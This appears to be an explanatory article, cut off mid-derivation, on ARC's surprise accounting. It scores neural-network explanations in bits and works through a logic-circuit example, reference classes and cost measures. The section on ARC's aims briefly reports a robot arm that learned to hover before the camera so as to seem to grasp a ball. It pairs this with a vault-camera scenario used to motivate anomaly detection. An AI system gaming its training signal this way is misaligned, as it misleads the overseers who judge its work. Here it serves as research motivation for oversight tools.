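# Surprise accounting: scoring an explanation of a neural network's behavior in bits

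## What surprise accounting is and what it scores

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of what a neural network does. The score is in bits, the unit information theory uses to measure improbability, and a lower score means a better explanation. The score combines how improbable the explanation's own content is with how improbable the network's behavior still looks to someone who has the explanation. Jacob Hilton proposed the method in June 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning machine-learning systems with human interests.

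### What there is to explain

A neural network is a very long calculation whose constants, the weights, come from an automatic training process rather than a programmer. Someone who has the weights can redo every step of the arithmetic and still not know why it leads to a particular result. For example, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he can generate random math problems of a simple kind and knows that the language model GPT-5.6 will solve a high share of them. But he can't work out that share from the model's internals; he has to run the model and count. By contrast, physicists and mathematicians can usually explain what they observe. If a simulation of billiard balls favors one side of the table, someone eventually finds an analysis of the dynamics that gives roughly the observed answer.

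Surprise accounting scores mechanistic explanations of a neural network's *behavior*, which can be any fact about the network, such as "it always outputs TRUE" or "its loss is L". (Loss measures how wrong the outputs are, and training reduces it.) A mechanistic explanation uses only the weights and the inputs, without mentioning where the weights came from. Such an explanation should be possible because the weights fix what the network computes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) sets aside the teleological explanation, which is that the network behaves as it does because someone trained it to. ARC wants formal explanations that a computer can check and use, even if they are too large for a person to understand, as they may be for a large network.

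That leaves open what counts as an explanation. Suppose a network has memorized a list of facts, and someone explains its correct answers with a table that has one row for each fact. The table may be the best explanation available if the network has only memorized, though it feels like cheating. Hilton judges the table by its score, so it is good enough unless an explanation that draws on how the network generalizes has a lower total.

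ARC's more practical reason for wanting a score is that it hopes to find explanations by computer, much as training finds weights. The search would start with a generic explanation full of adjustable numbers, then change them a little at a time in whichever direction improves the explanation. It can't start without a definite measure of improvement, and Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) lists surprise accounting as a candidate.

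### Surprise in bits

The surprise of an event that had probability $p$ is

$$\text{surprise} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit of surprise. A one-in-a-million event carries just under 20 bits, about the same as twenty heads in a row. An event that was certain carries none. Halving the probability adds one bit. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprises add, and it makes sense to keep a running total.

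A trained network is fixed, so either it outputs TRUE on every input or it doesn't. The probabilities in surprise accounting are therefore subjective: they describe the best guess of someone who has not done the whole calculation. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes this person as a clever gambler with limited computing power, who would put 50 percent on the trillionth digit of π being even, although that digit is fixed. The center's *Research update* (October 2024) makes the same point with a coin. A person picks a number $p$ at random between 0 and 1, mints a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and tosses it once. The right probability for heads depends on what someone knows: one half if they know only this procedure, $p$ if they also know $p$, and 0 or 1 if they saw the toss.

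An explanation changes what its reader knows, and so it changes how surprising the network's behavior is. Surprise is measured against the guess of an imaginary reader who has seen the explanation and done only the calculations in it, without looking at the network's outputs. The outputs are excluded because a person who has run the network on every input has no surprise left, even though they have explained nothing.

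### Heuristic explanations

The natural answer to what fraction of π's decimal digits are zeros is one tenth, because the digits look as though they were drawn at random, so each of the ten should appear equally often. This is a good reason to believe the answer, but it is not a proof. A proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern that might make zeros slightly scarcer or more common. When Hilton wrote in 2024, such a proof was out of reach, as were proofs of many other facts that seem to hold only because no hidden pattern prevents them.

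The argument about π is a *heuristic explanation*, meaning that it estimates a quantity by assuming there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. Hilton calls such explanations defeasible because, unlike the conclusion of a correct proof, their estimates can change when someone points out structure they left out.

Most of the assumptions rely on one rule, the *presumption of independence*. As Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state it in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, if one has estimates for the probabilities of two events and knows nothing about how the events are related, one should treat them as independent and multiply the estimates. They credit Terence Tao with stating the rule in essentially the same form in 2012.

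Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. The primality of $x$ has no obvious connection to that of $x+2$, so the default estimate of the probability that both are prime is $1/\ln^2 N$, or about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin pairs up to $N$. This estimate is decent but needs correcting, mostly because any prime $x$ greater than 2 is odd, so $x+2$ is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

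The same argument applied to $x$ and $x+1$ gives the same count, $N/\ln^2 N$, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such prime pairs. There is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument account for bad luck, but not for the chance that the person making the argument has missed something. Every number of bits in surprise accounting has the same limit, since it depends on the structure that people have noticed so far.

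A proof gives a guarantee, but a proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behavior. Hilton's example comes from an image-recognition network in which one neuron responds to curves and feeds a later neuron that does the same. The later neuron seems to detect curves because the earlier one does, but proving this would require showing that no other neuron acts as an "anti-curve detector" and cancels the signal. Researchers who take networks apart assume there isn't one until somebody finds it, and this is generally considered reasonable. A prover has to put a worst-case bound on each such possibility, and the bounds add up until the final guarantee is weak. Researchers have produced compact proofs for small networks, meaning proofs much shorter than a check of every input, but ARC does not expect the approach to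 work for large ones.

The last piece is the *estimator*, the algorithm that turns explanations into numbers. It takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about that quantity, and returns a best guess of its value. ARC's *Research update* illustrates how an estimator should behave using the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no arguments, the estimator should return 90, since there are twenty digits and a random digit averages 4.5. Given a calculation showing that the digit for 101 is 5, it should return 90.5. Given another showing that the digit for 102 is 4, it should return to 90, and with all twenty calculations it should return the true sum.

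Like a program that checks proofs, an estimator processes the arguments it receives and doesn't come up with its own. But an estimator always gives a number, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict without a valid proof. A valid argument can move the estimate further from the truth. Suppose three unknown quantities are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

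In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a sensible general-purpose estimator should have, and they knew of none that had all six. Two years later, the *Research update* still treated the search as unfinished. Since then ARC has built good estimators for particular kinds of network, including one that predicts the average output of a simple network on random inputs with less computation than sampling. Anyone scoring an explanation still has to choose an estimator, and the score in bits depends on that choice.

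### The score

Hilton's formula is a single sum:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{residual surprise}$$

*Residual surprise* is the half of the score that measures how unlikely the behavior still is to happen by chance, given the explanation. It is zero bits if the explanation makes the behavior inevitable, but most of the original bits remain if the explanation makes the behavior only somewhat more likely.

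The *surprise of the explanation* is the part of the score that comes from the explanation itself. Hilton describes it as the number of times the explanation "just 'worked out' for no apparent reason", or as the number of free parameters, meaning the places where its author had several options and picked the one that fit.

The example of twenty heads in a row shows why the explanation's own surprise must be counted. If someone explains the run by saying that the coin has heads on both sides, the tosses are no longer surprising, but it is surprising that the coin is two-headed. This is progress only if two-headed coins are more common than runs of twenty heads. If the explanation's own surprise weren't counted, one could explain any sequence of tosses by saying that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. The equivalent for a network is a list of its output on every input, which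 leaves no residual surprise but contains one unexplained coincidence per line. The empty explanation adds no surprise of its own but leaves the behavior as surprising as before. A good explanation has less total surprise than either because it finds a few regularities in the weights that account for many outputs. Hilton demonstrates this on a small circuit of logic gates.

The two parts correspond loosely to the length of a proof and the tightness of what it proves, with the advantage that both are measured in bits and can be added together. This approach resembles minimum description length, the statistical principle of preferring the model that takes the fewest bits to write down together with the data.

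The total surprise is also a rough guide to when to stop looking for a better explanation. Training, or whatever else produced the network, had to do a certain amount of selection to get the behavior, and that amount can also be measured in bits. Hilton argues that once an explanation's total surprise falls to that number, there is no reason to expect a better one.

So far the behavior being explained has been something already known to be true. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* pointed out that in practice people want to know whether a model will *ever* do some bad thing, and they can't start from the answer. Hilton replied that one would start from something that sampling can establish, such as "the model does this less than once in a million times", look for the best explanation of it, and then see how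 unlikely the bad thing is under that explanation. Or one could explain "the loss of the model is L", which should require a rich account of the model in general, and then adjust the explanation to focus on the rare cases. He added that ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting for events too rare to sample.

### What ARC wanted it for

ARC's interest in explanations began with a worry about models that behave well for the wrong reasons. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalls that OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it were grasping the ball. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a more serious case. A model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and in all its training examples the diamond appears on camera because it is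 there. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model still predicts a diamond on camera, but for a completely different reason. With an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in the ordinary cases, one could test whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction, and raise an alarm if it does not. This would be a step toward what ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it believes rather than what it expects a human to think.

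In October 2024 Hilton himself called surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details". A commenter on the same post objected that it does not show how heuristic arguments would help anyone understand a network better, and that it would instead measure the quality of explanations for systems people can already interpret. Hilton replied that he was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, and he called one that fits information-theoretic intuitions, as surprise accounting does, "quite a promising option". He was less attached to the idea that such a notion must rest on independence assumptions.

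According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC has since mostly set aside detecting wrong reasons, because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. It now works mainly on estimators that do at least as well as sampling. Christiano still bases the program on two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second less than 50% likely.

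## Scoring a small circuit step by step

The circuit in Hilton's Alignment Research Center post has 15 logic gates, few enough to score by hand.

### The circuit

The circuit takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and returns one output. It contains AND gates, which output TRUE only if both inputs are TRUE, and OR gates, which output TRUE if at least one input is TRUE. Any wire leading into a gate may carry a NOT, which flips the wire's value.

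Most of the gates form a top half and a bottom half, each with seven gates in the same arrangement. In each half, the eight inputs enter four gates in pairs, the four results enter two gates, and those two results enter one last gate. Both halves take the same inputs in the same places, so every gate and wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. A final OR gate combines the results of the two halves to give the circuit's output.

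Apart from this layout, the gates and NOTs look random. Yet the output is TRUE on every input anyone tries, and there are only $2^8 = 256$ to try. The behavior to explain is that the circuit always outputs TRUE. Hilton scores four explanations, each of which adds something to the one before:

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Residual surprise | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
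| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOTs in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also how the ANDs and ORs in the two halves match | 23 | 0 | 23 |

### Nothing, and then the final OR gate

Without an explanation, the best guess is that each output has an even chance of being TRUE, so each TRUE carries 1 bit. If one treats the 256 outputs as independent, the total is

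$$0 + 256 \cdot \log_2 \frac{1}{0.5} = 256 \text{ bits}.$$

Checking all 256 inputs one by one does no better, since the total is then 256 + 0. Christiano and colleagues used this case in 2022 to motivate a forerunner of the score, which added to the total for every step of an argument. They thought this too crude, because some steps are unsurprising.

The final gate is the easiest thing to point out. Two inputs have four combinations, and an OR gate outputs TRUE on three of them, so the guess for each output rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This costs 1 bit, on the assumption that the gate could as easily have been an AND:

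$$1 + 256 \cdot \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 \text{ bits}.$$

This one bit of explanation removes almost 150 bits of surprise. The explanation is still poor, because under it the chance that all 256 outputs are TRUE is only about one in $2^{106}$.

### The pattern of NOT gates

The NOTs on partner wires follow a pattern. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven pairs, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs could have matched or differed, so the pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation, bringing its total to 16.

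To see what the pattern does to the output, we can write TRUE as $+1$ and FALSE as $-1$. If two wires are each TRUE half the time, their correlation is the average of their product. It is $+1$ if they always agree, $-1$ if they always disagree and 0 if they are unrelated. Partner wires from the inputs always disagree, so their correlation starts at $-1$. Hilton states that it then halves at each layer, to $-0.5$, $-0.25$ and $-0.125$ at the last OR gate, and leaves a precise argument to the reader.

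The argument is short. With values of $\pm 1$, the two gates are

$$\text{OR}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a + b - ab), \qquad \text{AND}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + a + b + ab).$$

*Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) derives the numbers in the OR formula by averaging over the four input combinations. The constant, for example, is $\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$, because OR gives $+1$ on three combinations and $-1$ on one. At this stage nobody has noticed a pattern in the ANDs and ORs, so each gate is equally likely to be either. Averaging the two formulas cancels the constants and the products, and what remains is

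$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b).$$

So a gate of unknown type outputs, on average, half the sum of its inputs. Its partner in the other half has inputs $a'$ and $b'$ and averages $\tfrac{1}{2}(a' + b')$. If $a$ and $a'$ have correlation $r$, and so do $b$ and $b'$, the average product of the two outputs is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a+b)(a'+b')\big] = \tfrac{1}{4}(r + r + 0 + 0) = \frac{r}{2}.$$

The two zeros are the averages of $ab'$ and $ba'$. They are zero because the two wires in each product depend on different inputs. Before the next layer, either both outputs pass through a NOT or neither does. Flipping both signs doesn't change the product, so the correlation stays the same.

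In Hilton's rough version, the disagreement persists if the partner gates are of different types and vanishes if they are of the same type. This is exact at the first layer of gates and approximate after it. If the average product starts at $-0.5$, it becomes $-0.5625$ for partners of different types and $+0.0625$ for partners of the same type. The average of the two is still $-0.25$.

The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both of its inputs are FALSE, which has probability $(1 + r)/4$. With $r = -0.125$ that is 0.21875, so the guess for TRUE is 0.78125, and the total is

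$$16 + 256 \cdot \log_2 \frac{1}{0.78125} \approx 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 \text{ bits}.$$

The NOT pattern took 15 bits to specify and reduced the residual surprise by 15.08 bits. The net saving is so small because the random gates weaken a perfect disagreement at the inputs to a faint one at the output. The near tie also depends on the circuit's size. With four inputs, the same pattern would take 7 bits to specify and save fewer than 2, and with sixteen inputs it would take 31 and save about 1,950.

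Explaining only half of the pattern raises the total by 2.1 bits. Following one input through to the final gate means comparing four pairs of wires, which adds 4 bits and removes only 1.9. Hilton thinks of the "same" and "different" marks on pairs of wires as adjustable parts that an automatic search would set. A search that added one mark at a time and kept only improvements would therefore never keep a first mark for the NOTs.

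### The pattern of AND and OR gates

The remaining pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Under De Morgan's laws, the standard rules for negating ANDs and ORs, the opposite of "$a$ and $b$" is "not $a$, or not $b$". So if a gate in the top half computes "$x_1$ AND NOT $x_2$", its partner computes "NOT $x_1$ OR $x_2$", which is TRUE exactly when the top gate is FALSE. The same holds in the next layer, because the partner gates there also have opposite inputs and opposite types. The disagreement therefore no longer fades from layer to layer but stays at $-1$. The final OR gate combines a statement with its exact negation, so it always outputs TRUE.

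The seven pairs of gates cost 7 bits, and nothing about the behavior is surprising any more:

$$23 + 0 = 23 \text{ bits}.$$

These 7 bits removed 91, but only because the NOT pattern was already known. Without it, noticing the gates would have added 7 bits and removed none, raising the total from 107.25 to 114.25. An unknown NOT on each wire into the final gate makes that wire's value an even guess, whatever feeds into it. The two patterns together take 22 bits to describe and remove 106.25.

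This last explanation is a proof, whereas the earlier ones only show that the circuit's behavior is more likely. Hilton notes that, in general, the best explanation need not be a proof.

### When to stop looking

By Hilton's stopping test, 23 bits is low enough if it matches the amount of selection that produced the behavior. We can count the selection for this circuit because Hilton describes how he made it. He randomly chose AND or OR for each of the seven gates in the top half, and whether to put a NOT on each of the 14 wires into them. He then copied the top half, negated the copy using De Morgan's laws, and joined the two halves with an OR gate.

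The layout allows 45 two-way choices, one for each of the 15 gates and one for each of the 30 wires leading into them. The explanation fixes 23 of these and leaves 22 free. Hilton's random choices account for 21 of the free ones. The other is whether the two wires into the final gate both carry a NOT or neither does, which his recipe doesn't mention and which doesn't affect the output. So making the output always TRUE used up 23 bits of freedom, and the explanation accounts for all of them.

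Hilton concludes that there is no more structure to exploit, "unless my construction was accidentally redundant in some way" or some pattern arose by fluke. The construction was redundant. By De Morgan's laws, a NOT on a gate's output can be replaced by a NOT on each wire into the gate if the gate is switched from AND to OR, or from OR to AND. Doing this from the final gate back moves every NOT to the wires that come from the circuit's inputs and changes no output. In January 2026 ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post about very small trained networks, treated this kind of rewriting as adding no bits, since it gives an exactly equivalent network and doesn't depend on the network's particular numbers.

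The rewritten circuit has 15 gates and only 16 places for a NOT. Its halves are exact opposites if the eight pairs of input wires differ and the seven pairs of gates differ. With the final OR gate, the explanation costs

$$1 + 8 + 7 = 16 \text{ bits},$$

and the residual surprise is still zero. The 7 bits saved are the ones Hilton paid for the matching NOTs on the inner wires. The halves could have been opposites without that match, as long as the gates and NOTs further back made up for it.

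The selection also shrinks by 7 bits. The rewritten circuit has 31 choices, of which Hilton's recipe leaves 15 to chance and fixes 16. The total therefore matches the selection under both descriptions of the circuit, at 23 bits under one and 16 bits under the other. So a match rules out a better explanation only relative to a particular list of choices, and somebody may find a shorter list.

The amount of selection also depends on how the circuit came about. Suppose that someone had drawn random circuits with this layout and kept the first one that always outputs TRUE. The number of draws needed follows from a small calculation on the rewritten circuits. Say that two partners cover each other if at least one of them is TRUE on every input, and let $q$ be the chance that random partners do. For wires straight from the inputs $q$ is one half, since they cover each other when exactly one carries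 a NOT. Two OR gates cover each other if either pair of wires into them does, which has chance $2q - q^2$. An AND and an OR need both pairs to do so, with chance $q^2$, and two ANDs never cover each other. Averaged over the four combinations of gates, $q$ turns into

$$\frac{2q + q^2}{4}.$$

Three layers of gates reduce it from 0.5 to 0.31, then 0.18, then 0.098. The final gate is an OR half the time, so about 4.9 percent of random circuits always output TRUE. Selecting one takes only 4.3 bits.

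That is far below the empty explanation's 256 bits, because a random circuit's outputs on different inputs tend to agree. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* looks for a formal example of a coincidence too large to be chance. It drops "always outputs 1" as a candidate partly because, in some natural families of deep random circuits, most circuits give the same output whatever the input.

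A circuit found by random search would probably have a different explanation too. *Catalan satisfiability problem* (2013) proves that almost all very large random AND/OR trees that always output TRUE do so because they contain both $x$ and NOT $x$ for some variable $x$, with only OR gates between them and the output. In Hilton's layout, with the NOTs moved to the inputs, this pattern accounts for about two in five of the circuits that always output TRUE. The explanation involves seven OR gates and one pair of opposite input wires, so it takes 8 bits, not counting any bits for specifying which input is involved. Hilton's circuit can't be of this type, since every OR in one half corresponds to an AND in the other.

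Nobody has a recipe like Hilton's for a trained network, so it is harder to count the bits of selection done by training. The number of bits the weights take up gives an upper limit. ARC now says that an explanation gives "full understanding" of a network if its total surprise is as low as the amount of selection. ARC counted about 40 bits of total surprise for one network with ten weights, and judged that training had plausibly done about that much selection.

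### Circuits with nothing to point out

Some circuits allow no reduction in total surprise. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to predict an output is to run the function. Suppose such a circuit has eight inputs and one output, and we want to explain its outputs on all 256 possible inputs. The empty explanation scores 0 + 256 bits, and an explanation that lists the outputs scores 256 + 0.

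A hash function's gates may well contain patterns, since hash functions usually repeat the same operations many times. But pointing out a pattern leaves the guess for every output at one half, so each observation adds to the surprise of the explanation without reducing the residual. In the AND/OR circuit, the matching gates were worth 91 bits because they carried the disagreement between the halves through to the output. A hash function is designed to keep such relations from reaching the output, so Hilton doesn't expect anyone to do better than treating its output as random.

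A hash function that outputs TRUE about half the time needs little explanation, because half is what one would guess, but one that always output TRUE would be surprising. ARC bets that such surprises always have an explanation, and it has turned that bet into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backward. These circuits map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and researchers expect a random one to behave like a random shuffle. The surprising property is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. Each of the $2^{2n}$ such inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is about $e^{-2^n}$, or roughly $1.44 \cdot 2^n$ bits of surprise. ARC conjectures that a single fast checking program could recognize every circuit with this property, given a short enough hint for each, while for 99 percent of random circuits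 no hint would make the program accept.

A circuit can also have a reason for its behavior that nobody can find. Christiano and colleagues consider a circuit that always outputs 1, after someone has run it through an indistinguishability obfuscator, a cryptographic tool that hides how a program works without changing what it computes. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, nobody could then efficiently prove that the output is always 1, because an obfuscated circuit that outputs 0 on one hidden input would look the same. Sampling would still return only 1s. An explanation that takes few bits might still exist, since whoever obfuscated the circuit could provide the original and a record of the steps, but someone who starts from the obfuscated gates has no practical way to find it.

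## Counting the cost of the explanation

Hilton's 23 bits for the full explanation of the circuit are the sum of 23 terms of 1 bit each. Each term depends on an assumption about what the circuit could have been instead. Scoring another circuit or a trained network requires making such assumptions again.

### The reference class

The statement "the final gate is an OR" takes 1 bit to state only if AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely. The *reference class* is the set of possible circuits, with their probabilities, from which we treat the circuit as a random draw. Hilton described his in a reply to a comment on his post for the Alignment Research Center. It contains every circuit with the given layout. A separate fair coin flip decides whether each gate is an AND or an OR, and whether each wire has a NOT.

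Hilton called this choice somewhat arbitrary, and other choices give different bit counts. A gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. If all sixteen are equally likely, specifying an OR takes 4 bits. If the only options are AND, OR and exclusive-or (which outputs TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE), and they are equally likely, it takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If nine gates in ten are ORs, it takes about 0.15 bits, but the circuit's output would then be less surprising even before the explanation, because ORs tend to output TRUE.

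The OR gate removes almost 150 bits of surprise in Hilton's scoring, so a difference of 3 bits doesn't affect whether it improves the explanation. A difference that small can change which of two explanations scores better when their totals are close. In his reference class, adding the pattern of NOTs lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. If a wire instead carries a NOT with probability 1/4, two partner wires differ with probability 3/8 and match with probability 5/8. Each of the eight differing pairs then costs 1.42 bits and each of the seven matching pairs costs 0.68, so the pattern costs 16.07 bits instead of 15. The explanation with the pattern now totals 108.2 bits and the one without it totals 107.3, so their order reverses even though the circuit is the same.

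Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A marathon runner who smokes is in both the class of marathon runners and the class of smokers, and estimates of their chance of heart disease differ depending on which class is used. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) describe the traditional problem as an obstacle to estimating a single probability, and argue that statistical tools can reduce it for someone who makes many predictions at once. Surprise accounting usually scores one network at a time, so the traditional problem applies. A score in bits is therefore incomplete without its reference class, and two scores are comparable only if they share one.

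### Whether to pay for the location

The reader who prompted Hilton's reply also objected that an explanation mentioning an OR gate has to identify which gate it means, and picking one gate out of 15 takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits. Hilton's reply dealt with the types of gate and did not settle whether to count bits for the location. Another reader suggested spreading such bits over the whole circuit, for example by counting 1 bit once to establish that it uses only ANDs and ORs.

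Hilton describes the surprise of the explanation both as a count of free parameters and as a count of coincidences. The two counts give the same result for a gate's type but different results for its location. The pattern that accounts for about two in five of the always-TRUE circuits uses only OR gates to connect an input in one half, and its negation in the other, to the output. Its surprise is 8 bits for any particular input.

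If we count free parameters, the author of the explanation also had eight inputs to choose from, which adds 3 bits and makes 11. If we count coincidences, the charge goes down. The pattern had eight places in which to occur, so it is less remarkable to find it somewhere than to find it at one place named in advance. The chance that it occurs somewhere follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the chance that OR gates alone connect two partner wires to some input and its negation. For wires straight from the inputs, $u$ is 0.5. The next layer needs both partner gates to be ORs, which has chance 1/4, and at least one of the two pairs of wires into them to have the connection already. So each layer turns $u$ into

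$$\frac{2u - u^2}{4},$$

and $u$ falls from 0.5 to 0.19, 0.085 and 0.041. The final gate is an OR half the time, which leaves about 2 percent, or 5.6 bits.

If the score measures improbability, 5.6 bits is the right count, because the output is always TRUE whichever input has the pattern. It is also close to the 4.3 bits of selection needed to find an always-TRUE circuit by random search. The bits for the pattern's location can be left out only when the behavior follows without the location. The statement "some list of 256 outputs is correct" is certain to be true, so it adds 0 bits, but it gives no information about the outputs and leaves all 256 bits of residual surprise. Specifying the particular list removes that surprise but adds 256 bits to the explanation.

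The same reasoning can reduce the number of bits needed for the final gate. Specifying an OR among the sixteen possible gates takes 4 bits. But once we know that the two halves are opposites, we only need the final gate to output TRUE whenever its inputs differ. Four of the sixteen gates do that, so specifying this takes 2 bits.

### More than one reference class

Hilton wants to allow explanations that use reference classes other than his fair coins, or that combine several. For example, suppose that one circuit in a thousand comes from his recipe of copying and negating a random half, and that the other circuits come from coin flips. The statement "this circuit came from the recipe" then takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits and leaves no residual surprise, so it does better than the 23-bit explanation. The advantage grows with the size of the circuit. With sixteen inputs, listing every matched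 pair would take 47 bits, while the recipe would still take 10.

This is closer to how people reason, since people who notice that one half of a circuit mirrors the other suspect that somebody built it that way. But the score now depends on how common the recipe is. If half of all circuits came from it, the explanation would take 1 bit, and if one in a million did, it would take about 20. At about one in eight million, mirrored halves would be as likely to come from coin flips as from the recipe, and the recipe would lose its advantage. Nobody has data on how common the recipe is among circuits, let alone among trained networks.

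The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved toward explanations of this kind. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats a very unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other distribution, which the explanation should describe. It also acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

Hilton goes further and would perhaps allow "subjective" reference classes, which seem to match no precise set of probabilities. They arise when someone has two pieces of knowledge that belong to different classes. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) works through a case involving the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, one takes every way of choosing entries so that each row and each column contains exactly one, multiplies the entries in each choice,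 and adds up the products. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is $1 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 3 = 10$. No efficient method is known for large tables, so one has to estimate.

Someone who knows only which numbers are in each row can average the permanent over all ways of shuffling the entries within the rows. For the small table that gives 10.5. Someone who knows only which numbers are in each column gets 12 in the same way. A cruder estimate, which ignores both rows and columns and uses only the average entry, gives 12.5. The row and column estimates are averages over clear reference classes, and the natural way to merge them is to correct the crude estimate twice:

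$$12.5 \cdot \frac{10.5}{12.5} \cdot \frac{12}{12.5} = 10.08.$$

The merged estimate is much better than any of the three. It assumes that the row and column effects are independent after accounting for the crude estimate. But it doesn't seem to be the average over any class of tables, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which its errors average to zero. Linear regression weights the three estimates so that errors do average to zero, but it can give a negative permanent for a table with no negative entries. Most people would prefer the merged estimate, even though it lacks a precise class.

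Such estimates can be revised. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues merged two estimates in the same way for a harder quantity, the total weight of all closed routes that visit every point of a graph once. On graphs where a few connections carry most of the weight, the merged estimate was worse than the crudest one. The method did not account for random draws that pick the same connection twice, which violate both conditions. Correcting for this fixed the problem.

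In 2024 Hilton wrote that a paper on reference classes was in preparation but that the core issue remained unresolved. He most likely meant *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which he co-wrote and which appeared that October. However, ARC did not present it as a paper on reference classes, and most of the work in it dates from 2023. The paper examines whether a good estimator can be defined as one whose errors average out over a chosen distribution, and concludes that this is unlikely to succeed. It describes the seemingly arbitrary choice of distribution as perhaps the greatest limitation, and its authors would prefer a "distribution-free" view.

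Some difficulties remain even when the distribution is fixed. Finding the best linear combination of two estimates has been proved #P-hard even for a simple quantity, the average product of several correlated normal variables, so computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve it. ARC's later announcements, into 2026, include no paper devoted to reference classes, so whoever computes the score still has to choose the reference class.

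### Three measures of cost

A reference class assigns probabilities to gates and wires, but an explanation can also contain other things, such as a number or an instruction to do a calculation. Oliver Daniels, who has written about applying the score to several methods of explaining neural networks, found that ARC's writings are consistent with at least three ways of counting the bits in an explanation. He did not claim to speak for ARC.

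One is *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write the explanation $\pi$ down, beyond what an empty explanation takes:

$$S_{\text{length}}(\pi) = L(\pi) - L(\varnothing).$$

Another is *information gain*. Let $q$ be the default distribution over some unknown quantity $x$, and $p_\pi$ the distribution once the explanation is known. The cost is the average number of bits by which the explanation raises the probability of what actually occurs:

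$$S_{\text{gain}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log_2 \frac{p_\pi(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The remaining candidate is *computing cost*, the amount of arithmetic that the estimator $G$ does when it receives $\pi$:

$$S_{\text{compute}}(\pi) = \text{number of operations in running } G \text{ with } \pi.$$

Description length and information gain agree on the circuit's gates. It takes 1 bit to write down whether the final gate is an AND or an OR. An OR has probability 0.5 by default and probability 1 with the explanation, so the gain is also $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. A pair of partner gates has four possible combinations, each with a default probability of 0.25. Knowing that partners are of opposite types leaves two combinations with probability 0.5 each. The gain is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit per pair and 7 bits for seven pairs, which matches the seven one-bit marks needed to write them down. The 15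 pairs of wires work the same way, so both measures give 23 bits for the full explanation.

The two counts agree only when every default gives both options equal probability. If nine gates in ten are ORs, marking the final gate as an OR still takes 1 bit, but the gain is only 0.15 bits. A code that gives common gates shorter descriptions would make the counts agree again.

### The price of a correlation

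The two measures can differ completely in neural networks, whose wires carry numbers. Suppose the values on two wires each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1). We presume by default that they are independent, then add the explanation that they have correlation $r$.

Specifying $r$ to two decimal places takes about 8 bits, whether the correlation is weak or strong, because there are 201 possible values from −1 to 1.

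For the information gain we need the ratio between the two bell-shaped distributions. Its logarithm, in natural units, is

$$\ln\frac{p_\pi(x,y)}{q(x,y)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2) - \frac{x^2 - 2rxy + y^2}{2(1-r^2)} + \frac{x^2+y^2}{2}.$$

When the explanation is correct, $x^2$ and $y^2$ each average 1 and $xy$ averages $r$. The middle term then averages −1 and the last term averages +1, so they cancel. Converted into bits, the gain for each input is

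$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2).$$

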